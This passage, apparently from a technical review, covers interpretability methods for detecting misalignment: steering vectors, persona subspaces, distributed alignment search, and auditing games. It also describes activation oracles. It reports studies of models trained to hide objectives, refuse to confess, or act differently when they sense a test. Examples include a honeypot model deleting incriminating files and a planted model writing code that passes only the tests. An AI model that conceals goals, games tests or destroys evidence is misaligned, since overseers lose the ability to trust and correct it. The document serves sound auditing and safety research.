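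Two properties of the activations predicted which sets would work. One is how well the individual differences agree, measured by their average cosine similarity with the steering vector. If a set contains the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the steering vector is their average, (1, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but their cosine similarity with it is only 0.45, so the vector describes neither of them well.

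The other property is how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. Braun projected all the activations onto the line through the two averages and calculated:

separation = distance between the two averages ÷ √(average of the two variances)

If the averages lie at 1 and −1 and each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, the separation is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 2, the separation is 1 and many activations for matching answers lie on the wrong side of the midpoint. Sets with better agreement or clearer separation had larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved in the wrong direction.

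Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is too simple to describe how the model represents the behaviour. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two measures are correlated with each other and he didn't vary either one while holding the rest fixed. The main results also come from one layer of one model, with single-token answers. Still, both measures take little compute to calculate from activations the analyst has already collected. If a vector meant to capture misalignment scores poorly on them, a weak steering result is little evidence about whether misalignment is present.

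*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) looked for a way to predict which concepts can be steered and at which layer. It used the logit lens to measure how often the top-ranked token at each layer was already the right answer. Across 24 matched tasks with two possible answers, the highest accuracy at any layer predicted the strength of steering well, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. For tasks that differed in format and number of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

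A model's activations can also contain information that is hard to steer. On questions about capital cities, a small trained network recovered every answer from Gemma 2 2B's activations, while the logit lens recovered only 28% at its best layer. In another test, Billa steered prompts whose answer was "London" towards "Paris". The steering vector had no effect at the middle layer, the usual choice, but worked at layer 22 of 26.

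This result probably doesn't carry over to misalignment. Billa's score and his measure of success both concern a single next token, and the last layers are closest to producing it. *Where is the Mind?*, by contrast, reports that steering for persona traits is strongest in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones. An analyst who studies long answers still has to try several layers.

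### Steering against evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Google DeepMind's main example of a useful partial explanation is the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The model often wrote that it was being tested, and Anthropic wanted to know whether it behaved well because of this awareness. They chose 14 vectors that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

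The researchers subtracted one vector at a time, at every token. They adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without badly damaging the text, and left out garbled transcripts. The main test was a set of 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. They also used scenarios about research sabotage and financial crime.

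| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the honeypots, subtracting any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests significantly less often, but subtracting only some of them led to misaligned actions. Ten random features of the same length as the chosen features reduced the mentions by less and caused no misaligned actions. This is good evidence that the result doesn't come just from disturbing the model. The control is weaker for the vectors from pairs of prompts, because the researchers did not scale those vectors to the same length as the features.

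Anthropic notes that the steered model was still no worse than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots. With 100 prompts, the steered model's 9% is too close to 11% to distinguish the two. The gap was much clearer for research sabotage, where Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time.

The findings have other possible explanations. A vector might partly represent the model's ethical tendencies as well as its awareness of tests, although neither the prompts nor the feature labels mention good or bad behaviour. Steering might also have weakened the model's reasoning, since in one transcript the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Finally, subtracting a fixed vector can reverse a concept instead of removing it. If an activation contains 2 units of a direction and the researchers subtract 5, the result is −3, which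 could act as a strong signal that the situation is real.

The researchers therefore also studied the model without steering, using 1,000 honeypot transcripts from an earlier version that misbehaved more often. They measured four features that had grown more active during training. Among transcripts that did not mention a test, these features were slightly better than chance at predicting whether the model would misbehave. Awareness of tests seems to play some part in the model's natural behaviour, but these features explain only a small share of it.

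Nobody knows how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have acted if it had believed the scenarios were real, so there is no correct figure to compare with the 9%. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a similar project with model organisms trained to act differently during evaluations, where researchers can compare the steered behaviour with what the model learned to do.

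## Testing whole subspaces

A steering vector is a single direction, and a broad disposition may need more than one. A model could represent a reckless speaker and a deceitful speaker along partly separate directions, and one vector would only average the two. A subspace, the set of all combinations of a few directions, can include both. But subspaces are harder to check, because a combination of directions can change a model's output even if the model never uses that combination.

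### Finding several directions at once

An analyst usually starts with many pairs of activations and subtracts one activation in each pair from the other. Suppose four pairs give the differences (2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). Their average is (2, 0, 0), so a steering vector built from them points along the first axis. Removing that direction still leaves a second entry of 1 or −1 in every difference, so a fifth of each difference's squared length remains.

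Singular value decomposition, which also works on weight changes, recovers what the average loses. Applied to the stack of differences, it finds the direction that captures as much of the differences as possible, then the best direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Here it returns (1, 0, 0) with a singular value of 4 and (0, 1, 0) with a singular value of 2, and these two directions fully describe all four differences. In real data the singular values fall gradually, so the analyst has to choose the subspace's rank, which is the number of directions to keep.

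Removing a subspace works like removing a direction. For perpendicular directions q₁ to qₖ, each of length one:

new activation = h − (q₁ · h) q₁ − … − (qₖ · h) qₖ

This sets k components to zero, which is only one of the possible replacement values.

### How much two subspaces overlap

Many sets of directions describe the same subspace. The plane that contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) also contains (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0). Comparing two subspaces one direction at a time can therefore mislead, and the usual measure compares every direction u in one with every direction v in the other:

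overlap = sum over all pairs of (uᵢ · vⱼ)² ÷ k

The result is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. If we compare the plane above with a second plane containing (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), the four dot products are 1, 0, 0 and 0.6, so the overlap is (1 + 0.36) ÷ 2 = 0.68.

Two random planes in three dimensions overlap by 0.67 on average, so that overlap is not as high as it looks. The squared entries of a vector of length one add up to 1. If the vector points in a random direction, each of the d dimensions accounts for 1 ÷ d of the total on average, and any k dimensions together account for k ÷ d. For random planes in three dimensions, the average overlap is therefore 2 ÷ 3. For random rank-4 subspaces of a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions, it is 4 ÷ 5,120 = 0.00078, so an overlap of 0.513 is 657 times chance.

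### A persona subspace from before fine-tuning

The figure of 0.513 comes from Nadaf, whose July 2026 preprint asks whether the structure behind emergent misalignment exists before any harmful training. OpenAI's persona features suggested that it does. Nadaf looked for it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as released, in three steps:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt.
2. The model reads this answer twice, with exactly the same tokens. One reading follows a system prompt that describes "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other follows a description of a careful and helpful writer.
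3. At each of 24 middle layers, the analyst averages the residual stream over the answer's tokens in both readings and subtracts one average from the other.

Twelve questions and 24 layers gave 288 differences for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Nadaf kept the four leading singular vectors in each domain. The answer is the same in both readings, so its content can't explain the differences. The differences could still partly reflect the wording of the two descriptions, and they don't show that the model would act on either description.

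The overlaps between domains ranged from 0.479 to 0.545. Nadaf built control subspaces in the same way from contrasts of style, such as formal and casual writing, and of topic:

| Contrast | Average overlap between domains | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 |
| Style | 0.801 | 1,025 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 582 |

All three are hundreds of times above chance, so the figure of 657 is weak evidence of anything specific to personas. It mostly shows that a model's activations are far from random. Nadaf argues that style scores highest because formal writing looks much the same in medicine and in code.

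To test whether the persona subspace is just part of the style subspace, he merged the four domains into one rank-8 subspace for each contrast. The persona subspace overlapped the style subspace by 0.182 and the topic subspace by 0.097, both below the limit of 0.30 he had set in advance. About 82% of the persona subspace therefore lies outside the style subspace. However, 0.182 is more than 100 times the rank-8 chance level of 0.0016, so the persona subspace is partly stylistic. Other style prompts might have captured more of it.

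In another comparison, he used a more demanding baseline. The activations of three published models, misaligned by different datasets, had shifted in much the same direction, with an agreement score of 0.90. The geometric chance level was 0.014, but random adapters put through the same calculation scored 0.11. Chance levels calculated from geometry alone can be far too low, and running the whole procedure on something meaningless, such as random adapters, gives a fairer baseline.

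### Removing the subspace during training

For the interventions, Nadaf extracted a separate subspace of up to four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. The overlap figures are for the subspace pooled across layers, so they don't apply exactly to the subspaces he removed.

He fine-tuned the model on bad financial advice and subtracted the subspace from the activations at every token throughout training. The subtraction also blocked training signals from passing back through those directions. He turned the subtraction off before testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned. The misaligned rate fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%.

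The result held in several variations. With a dataset about extreme sports, removing the subspace reduced misalignment from 25.9% to 0.0%. After a second pass through the financial data, misalignment was 0.02% with removal and 25.3% without it. By contrast, Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on misalignment features had stopped working with longer training. The persona subspace partly overlaps with a direction for the model's default assistant character, so removing it might have worked by disturbing that character. But misalignment was still 0.0% when Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction before removing it.

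The removal also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. The share of finance questions that drew the trained kind of bad advice fell from 90.2% to zero, although Nadaf had required a fall of no more than five points. This measure isn't independent of the misaligned rate, but the model may have become unable to learn to give reckless advice, in which case it had no narrow behaviour to generalise.

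Another of his experiments makes this explanation more plausible. He stopped fine-tuning from changing the weights along eight directions that misaligned models had used, and separately measured how readily the model could portray a capable bad character on request. That score, a log-probability margin, fell from 9.31 to 3.50, but was 9.56 with a random constraint of the same size. He did not run this test on the model trained without the persona subspace.

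The random subspace is also a weak control, as random subspaces of equal size usually are, and all three training runs with it used the same draw. The style subspace would have been a stronger control, since the model clearly uses it.

### Adding the subspace

For the opposite test, Nadaf added a vector to the original model at the same three layers, setting its length as a percentage of the typical activation length there. At 30%, 45.4% of answers were misaligned, more than after fine-tuning, and 98% were coherent. At 50%, fewer than 5% of answers were coherent. The 45.4% figure averages over groups of related prompts and leaves out answers close to the training topic. Including those answers and counting every answer equally gives 58.3%.

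The vector was only the leading direction of the subspace at each layer, so the experiment is evidence that one direction per layer is sufficient. The removal experiment used up to four. No training run removed the leading direction alone, so one direction might have been enough there too.

### Edits to the weights

Nadaf also trained only the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, deleting from every update the part that wrote into the persona subspace. The misaligned rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the deletion. Fine-tuning can apparently cause activity in the subspace without writing to it directly, perhaps because later layers convert what it writes elsewhere.

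Three edits to models that had already been fine-tuned failed as well:

- He tried to separate the general tendency from the ability to portray a bad author and delete only the tendency. The ability suffered more.
- He subtracted the persona part from the weight changes of the three published misaligned models. It made up only 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not reliably reduce misalignment.
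- He removed the subspace from the output of the writing matrices, then repeated the extraction. About 97% of the subspace he found lay inside the one he had just cleared.

In the third case, the edited model could still produce activations in the subspace by some other route. Nadaf describes the subspace as having re-formed, but his procedure includes no further training that could have rebuilt it. He also found that adding the persona direction raised the preference for misaligned answers at the same strength as before the edit. That is less surprising, because a vector added directly to the residual stream largely bypasses the matrices he had edited.

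These failures don't show that every weight edit would fail. All three translated the subspace into weights in the same way, and he did not try editing the directions in which the misaligned models' weight changes are concentrated. The results also rest on log-probability margins, with no judged answers.

The study is a single-author preprint on one model, fine-tuned only with LoRA. It leaves open whether pre-training or later chat training created the subspace. Some outside evidence supports the removal result. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt removed a persona direction while training models of two other sizes, and that misalignment fell in both. But when they steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the direction during training, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that pushing the component below zero gave training something to compensate for.

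### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues had already published concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. It also removes directions from the activations throughout training, and Nadaf calls it the closest existing method to his own. Unlike Nadaf, they found the directions by comparing the base model with a fine-tuned one, so they first needed a model that had already become misaligned. When they repeated the training without those directions, misalignment fell by about a factor of ten.

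This method is more natural for someone who already has a misbehaving model, because it doesn't require guessing what went wrong, whereas Nadaf had to describe a reckless writer in advance. But a comparison with a fine-tuned model also picks up the subject of the training data, so the analyst has to work out which directions carry the unwanted behaviour before removing any.

Directions taken from a misaligned model can show what fine-tuning relied on, but not that it existed before fine-tuning. Nadaf fixed his subspace before training any misaligned model, so his evidence that the structure already existed is better. His comparison doesn't report how much of the narrow behaviour survives concept ablation, so it can't show whether removing the broad behaviour requires losing the narrow one.

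### Learning a subspace from its effects

Singular vectors show where activations differ, whether or not the difference affects the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for directions based on how patching them changes the output. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) start from a simple program that might describe what a network computes, then search for the directions that hold one of the program's variables.

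One of their examples is a tiny network that should output "yes" only when both inputs are 1. It has two neurons and outputs "yes" if their values add up to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) produce the neuron values (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) produce (0.60, 1.28). Suppose an analyst tries to change the first input's stored value from 0 to 1 by copying the first neuron's value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run. The neuron values become (0.60, 0.94), which add up to 1.54, so the network wrongly outputs "no".

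The neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20°. Undoing the rotation gives (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing the first coordinate of (0, 1) with that of (1, 1) gives (1, 1). Rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), which adds up to 1.88, so the network now outputs "yes". The network had stored the first input across both neurons.

In a language model nobody knows the rotation, so DAS learns it by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed:

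loss = cross-entropy between the model's output after the swap and the answer the program would give

The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the program's answer. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on two tasks, but even a perfect score can leave the meaning of a subspace unclear. In a language model that judged whether one sentence implied another, they found what looked like a representation of the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal". On closer study, it encoded only the identities of the two words, not their relation.

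Later versions of the search take less computation and are more flexible. The version in *RAVEL* (2024) learns only the few directions it needs instead of a full rotation. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns how many directions to use. To apply this to a misaligned model, an analyst could swap activations between the fine-tuned model and the base model, and train the directions to shift the margin between fixed good and bad answers.

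### The patching illusion

A search for directions that change a model's output can find directions the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, and it can occur with only two dimensions.

Suppose one prompt produces the activation (1, 0) and another produces (−1, 0). The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts, but no later part of the model reads it. The second would change the output, but it is always 0. An analyst now patches from the first prompt into the second along the direction v = (1, 1) ÷ √2:

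component of (1, 0) along v = 1 ÷ √2

component of (−1, 0) along v = −1 ÷ √2

patched activation = (−1, 0) + (2 ÷ √2) × v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. Patching either coordinate alone wouldn't change the output, because later layers ignore the first and the second is 0 on both prompts. Patching along a direction that combines the two does change it, because the difference between the prompts in the first coordinate alters the second, which later layers read. The output therefore changes through a route that the model doesn't use on either prompt.

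The hidden activations of an MLP are a likely place for this to happen. In GPT-2 small, an MLP turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the sentences about Mary and John to find a direction for whether the repeated name comes first or second. They searched in the MLP of layer 8, which the original circuit study had found unimportant, and in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much patching reduced the model's preference for the right name. Values above 100% mean the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

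| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that can affect later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its ineffective part was removed, and patching the entire MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. Every direction in this residual stream can affect some later part of the model, so the researchers defined the direction's effective part as the part that the three Name Mover Heads read. The residual-stream direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which these heads' attention is most sensitive.

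### The reply

DAS's developers objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which argues that these are ordinary facts about how networks store information, and that the test for illusions can reject a good direction.

Wu and colleagues' counterexample is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the hidden values (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second value plus the third, which is x. The third value carries the signal, since patching it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. Yet its direction, (0, 0, 1), has an ineffective part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they patched along only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the output was 1.8. The direction had lost 80% of its effect, so it would count as an illusion under the test.

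This depends on the vector's length. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45. Rescaled, it becomes (0, 0.89, 0.45), and the patch changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8). The output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so nothing is lost. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales the vectors, but they expected this to make the loss larger. The rescaled test doesn't settle the dispute either, because the toy network is too small to show whether the test works. Only one direction in the network affects the output, so the illusory direction (1, 1, 0) ÷ √2 also passes.

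Their broader argument doesn't depend on this example. A model's inputs make its activations vary in many directions, which can include directions that later layers ignore, so a direction the model uses may have a part that has no effect. Makelov and colleagues had already acknowledged that the distinction can depend on the choice of coordinates: after a suitable rotation of the toy network, the illusory direction and the genuine one trade places. They also acknowledged that the MLP in GPT-2 could contain two subspaces whose effects normally cancel. But they considered this unlikely, partly because they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This control is persuasive because a layer with random weights can't contain a mechanism that the model learned in training.

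The two groups also disagree about how to score a patch. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their score in the original paper, arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so three parts with effects of this size could together reverse the answer. The same disagreement could arise over the margin used for emergent misalignment.

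The reply is most convincing about a second experiment, on factual recall. In it, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A direction trained on a single pair can learn just to produce the other prompt's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

The two groups' measurements agree on the sentences about Mary and John. Wu and colleagues' swaps succeeded about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, and Wu and colleagues also conclude that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. They tested the attention heads in layer 8 as well and found that no single head was enough. Swapping the two most important heads together succeeded less than 20% of the time, so even this simple variable is spread over several parts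 of the model.

### Checks on a patched subspace

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) treat the illusion as one case of a wider problem. They point out that combining parts of two normal activations can produce an abnormal one. Suppose a model's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first entry of (1, 0) and the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which has length 1.41 and lies outside the circle. They found that steering along average differences, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and Boundless DAS all moved activations away from their normal range.

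A patched activation that differs from normal ones is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but it can also switch on a pathway that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues added a term to the training of Boundless DAS that keeps patched activations closer to normal ones, and in a 7-billion-parameter model this didn't reduce accuracy. Potts, who co-wrote the reply to Makelov and colleagues, also worked on this study.

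An analyst who has found a subspace that changes a model's behaviour can run several checks:

- Remove the part of the subspace that later layers can't read, rescale the rest to length one, and patch again. If most of the effect disappears, the subspace may be illusory.
- Patch the whole component. An effect that appears only in the subspace is suspicious, although two cancelling subspaces would give the same result.
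- Measure how much ordinary activations vary along the part that affects the output. In an illusion, that part hardly varies.
- Repeat the search after replacing the component's weights with random ones.
- Test the subspace on prompts with new names, subjects and wording.
- Search in the residual stream where possible, since later layers are less likely to ignore any part of it.

The way an analyst finds a subspace also affects the risk. If activations never vary along a direction in the data, the differences between them have no component along it, and neither do the singular vectors with singular values above zero. A subspace built from those singular vectors therefore can't include a direction like the one in the example if it is inactive on the texts used to build the subspace. A learned subspace can include one, because its training rewards any effect on the output.

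Nadaf's persona subspace is therefore unlikely to be a case of the illusion, but adding a vector 30% as long as a typical activation can still push a model's activations outside their normal range. An analyst could judge whether that strength is realistic by comparing it with how far fine-tuning moves the activations along the same direction.

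## Tests on models with known hidden training

Most of the experiments described so far began with a known behaviour, such as harmful advice, and looked for the part of the model responsible. An analyst with an unfamiliar fine-tuned model may not know what to look for. Auditing games test how well people and their tools perform in this situation. One team trains a hidden property into a model, a second team investigates the model with a given set of tools, and the organisers compare the second team's answer with the property the first team trained in.

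Kassem and colleagues knew what each of their ten models had learned when they checked whether steering with a feature changed the trained behaviour. A feature could pass that check and still mean nothing to someone who had to pick it out without knowing what the model had learned. In an auditing game, the investigators have to think of the right explanation and reject the wrong ones. The organisers can also take a tool away and see whether the investigators do worse. This makes auditing games a natural example of the proxy tasks that Google DeepMind's interpretability team favours.

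### The hidden-objectives game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an influential game with a model whose hidden goal was to satisfy the biases of reward models. Lindsey and colleagues later traced the same model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, acquired this goal. It was first trained on text that included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 preferences, some harmless and others harmful, such as an aversion to sending people to a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal this. Researchers can use the other five to check whether the model learned a general goal or only 47 separate habits.

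*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. The teams' methods included inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder. But four teams are too few to compare tools, and people who have learned the answer can't take the test again.

Bricken and colleagues got around this in 2025 by giving the same model to an AI agent, which can start over as often as needed. Their agent succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own training data, but failed with one trained on text that left out the documents about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer from this result that the autoencoder may have been mainly a complicated way to search the training data. If so, we can learn little from the agent's success about what an autoencoder can find without that data.

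### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark on which an agent can play such games thousands of times. It has 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery, invented citations on AI safety or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it. The other half learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.

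Many of these models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them again not to confess. They trained half of each group with supervised fine-tuning on answers with the confessions edited out, and the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions. Every behaviour therefore exists in four versions.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating and usually had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. There were 16 runs for each model in each of 13 set-ups, or 11,648 in total.

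The most successful tools changed how the investigator agent prompted the model. "Prefilling" sets the first words of the model's answer, "user sampling" makes the model write the user's next message, and "text completion" removes the chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results together. Petri, a separate auditing agent, holds conversations with the model and gives the investigator summaries of them.

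| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text completion leads because of its results on the models trained on documents. It succeeded on 86.6% of runs with the supervised version of these models and 82.6% with the KTO version. Its overall rate implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Without a chat format, a model trained on documents tends to produce similar documents, so this tool probably works partly by recovering the training data.

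Five tools used the model's internals: two kinds of steering vector, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confession | Average effect of an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | +6.7 points |
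| Conversations | Supervised | within 1 point of zero |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The activation oracle and a vector that steered the model towards confessing were the strongest of the five. The autoencoder and the logit lens helped little on any kind of model. Among the models trained on conversations and then with KTO, which were the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

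Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One behaviour, scepticism towards AI regulation, appeared only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In a version trained on documents, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, because features about regulation and government led the agent to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, but in 15 with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

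### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether the tools' output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test did not always help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the agent never tried it. Other tools misled the agent. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them. Agents also sometimes saw the right evidence but missed its meaning. One model secretly cheated on coding problems by writing answers that fitted only the tests. The autoencoder showed features for the format of programming competitions, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

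These results are evidence against judging a tool by how convincing its output looks to people who already know the answer. They are weaker evidence that internal tools are of little use, because the autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle each analysed the same 50 general prompts, and the agent couldn't choose others. A behaviour that depends on an unusual topic may barely show up on those prompts. But the agent could give the scaffolded prompting tools hints about what to try.

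None of the internal tools compared the model with its base model. Szablewski and colleagues ran activation oracles and the logit lens with and without this comparison, and found that it gave better results whenever the scores rose above the noise. They point out that many real frontier models have no natural reference model. However, an analyst who has just fine-tuned a model can normally use its base model as the reference.

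The scoring also doesn't penalise wrong guesses. An agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is correct, so an analyst would still have to work out which guess was right. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an agent would wrongly report one in a harmless model.

### Other tests and other training recipes

*Pando* (2026) isolates a tool's contribution more strictly. Each model learns a hidden rule, a small decision tree that gives a yes-or-no answer from ten named fields, such as those on a form. Every agent sees the same ten random inputs with the model's answers, and some also see a tool's output for those inputs. All the agents then predict the model's answers to new inputs. Because they share the same examples, a higher score can be credited to the tool. The setting is artificial but should be easier than a real audit, so a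 tool that fails here is unlikely to do well on harder problems.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also scores tools by how much they improve an agent's predictions, and it raises the same doubts about narrowly trained model organisms.

Test results can depend on how a behaviour was planted. Szablewski and colleagues trained some models to mention submarines using AI-written data and others using existing data. The habit was equally strong in both groups, but the models trained on AI-written data were consistently harder to interpret. Results also varied for distilled models, which learned a quirk from a teacher model's answers. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 28.9% of the time when the teacher had learned from example answers, and 5.6% of the time when it had learned from preference training.

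### How activation oracles work

Activation oracles are attractive because an analyst can simply ask a question. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built them by fine-tuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. A prompt to the oracle contains a row of question marks as placeholders, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the second layer, the researchers add one activation v from the studied model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

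new activation = h + ‖h‖ × (v ÷ ‖v‖)

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the oracle receives (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The rescaling keeps the direction of v but discards its length. This could matter when v is the difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one, because a tiny, meaningless difference is scaled to the same length as a large one.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it received. These activations all came from the model before any further fine-tuning. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took ten hours on one high-end GPU, and that oracle can be used on any number of fine-tuned versions of the model.

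The main test used models trained to keep secrets. Some played a guessing game in which they must never say a certain word. The oracle named that word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used model internals. On models that followed a concealed instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best such method. It matched or beat the best prompting method on two of the three kinds of secret.

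Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle activation differences from six models fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. The oracle did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens and slightly better than prompting. The oracle and the lens both earned an average grade of 2 out of 5, for naming the subject of the training data. Half of that data was ordinary chat, and only one of the six models showed emergent misalignment, so the test can't show whether an oracle would recognise broad misalignment.

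### Answers that do not come from the activations

An oracle is a capable language model, so it can give a plausible answer without reading anything interesting from the activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes how this happens. An activation contains a lot of information about the nearby text, so the oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it (text inversion). The answer may be correct, but the analyst could have got it by reading the text. The oracle can also answer from its general knowledge. The publicly released oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and invented details when pressed.

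Researchers can test an oracle by asking about something that is not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the models only the sentence "My name is" with one of the names. Oracles for the open-weight models named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy of the model. The fine-tuned models answered such questions correctly more than 80% of the time. The oracles therefore recovered some knowledge stored only in the weights, but missed most of it.

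In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) used the same idea in training. They split a model's written reasoning in two and had another language model write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausibly answerable from the model's activations on that text. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, this training data raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310, and all their changes together raised it to 0.435.

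Another check is to give an ordinary language model the text and ask it the same question. Bauer and colleagues did this for a task where the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 and beat the text-only model when it was given the last 50 activations. It scored 1.26 when it was given only the final activation, so giving an oracle too little input can make it look worse than it is.

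Results also depend on how answers are scored. When asked whether a model was flattering the user, the original oracle tended to answer "No" and was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. When Bauer and colleagues instead compared the logits for "Yes" and "No", a random example of flattery scored higher than a random example without it 83% of the time.

Repeating a question helps filter out guesses. In the secret-word guessing game, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues drew ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed. This rule accepted an answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. Agreement alone doesn't prove that an answer came from the activations, though, because an oracle can repeat the same biased guess ten times.

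### Turning a description back into an activation

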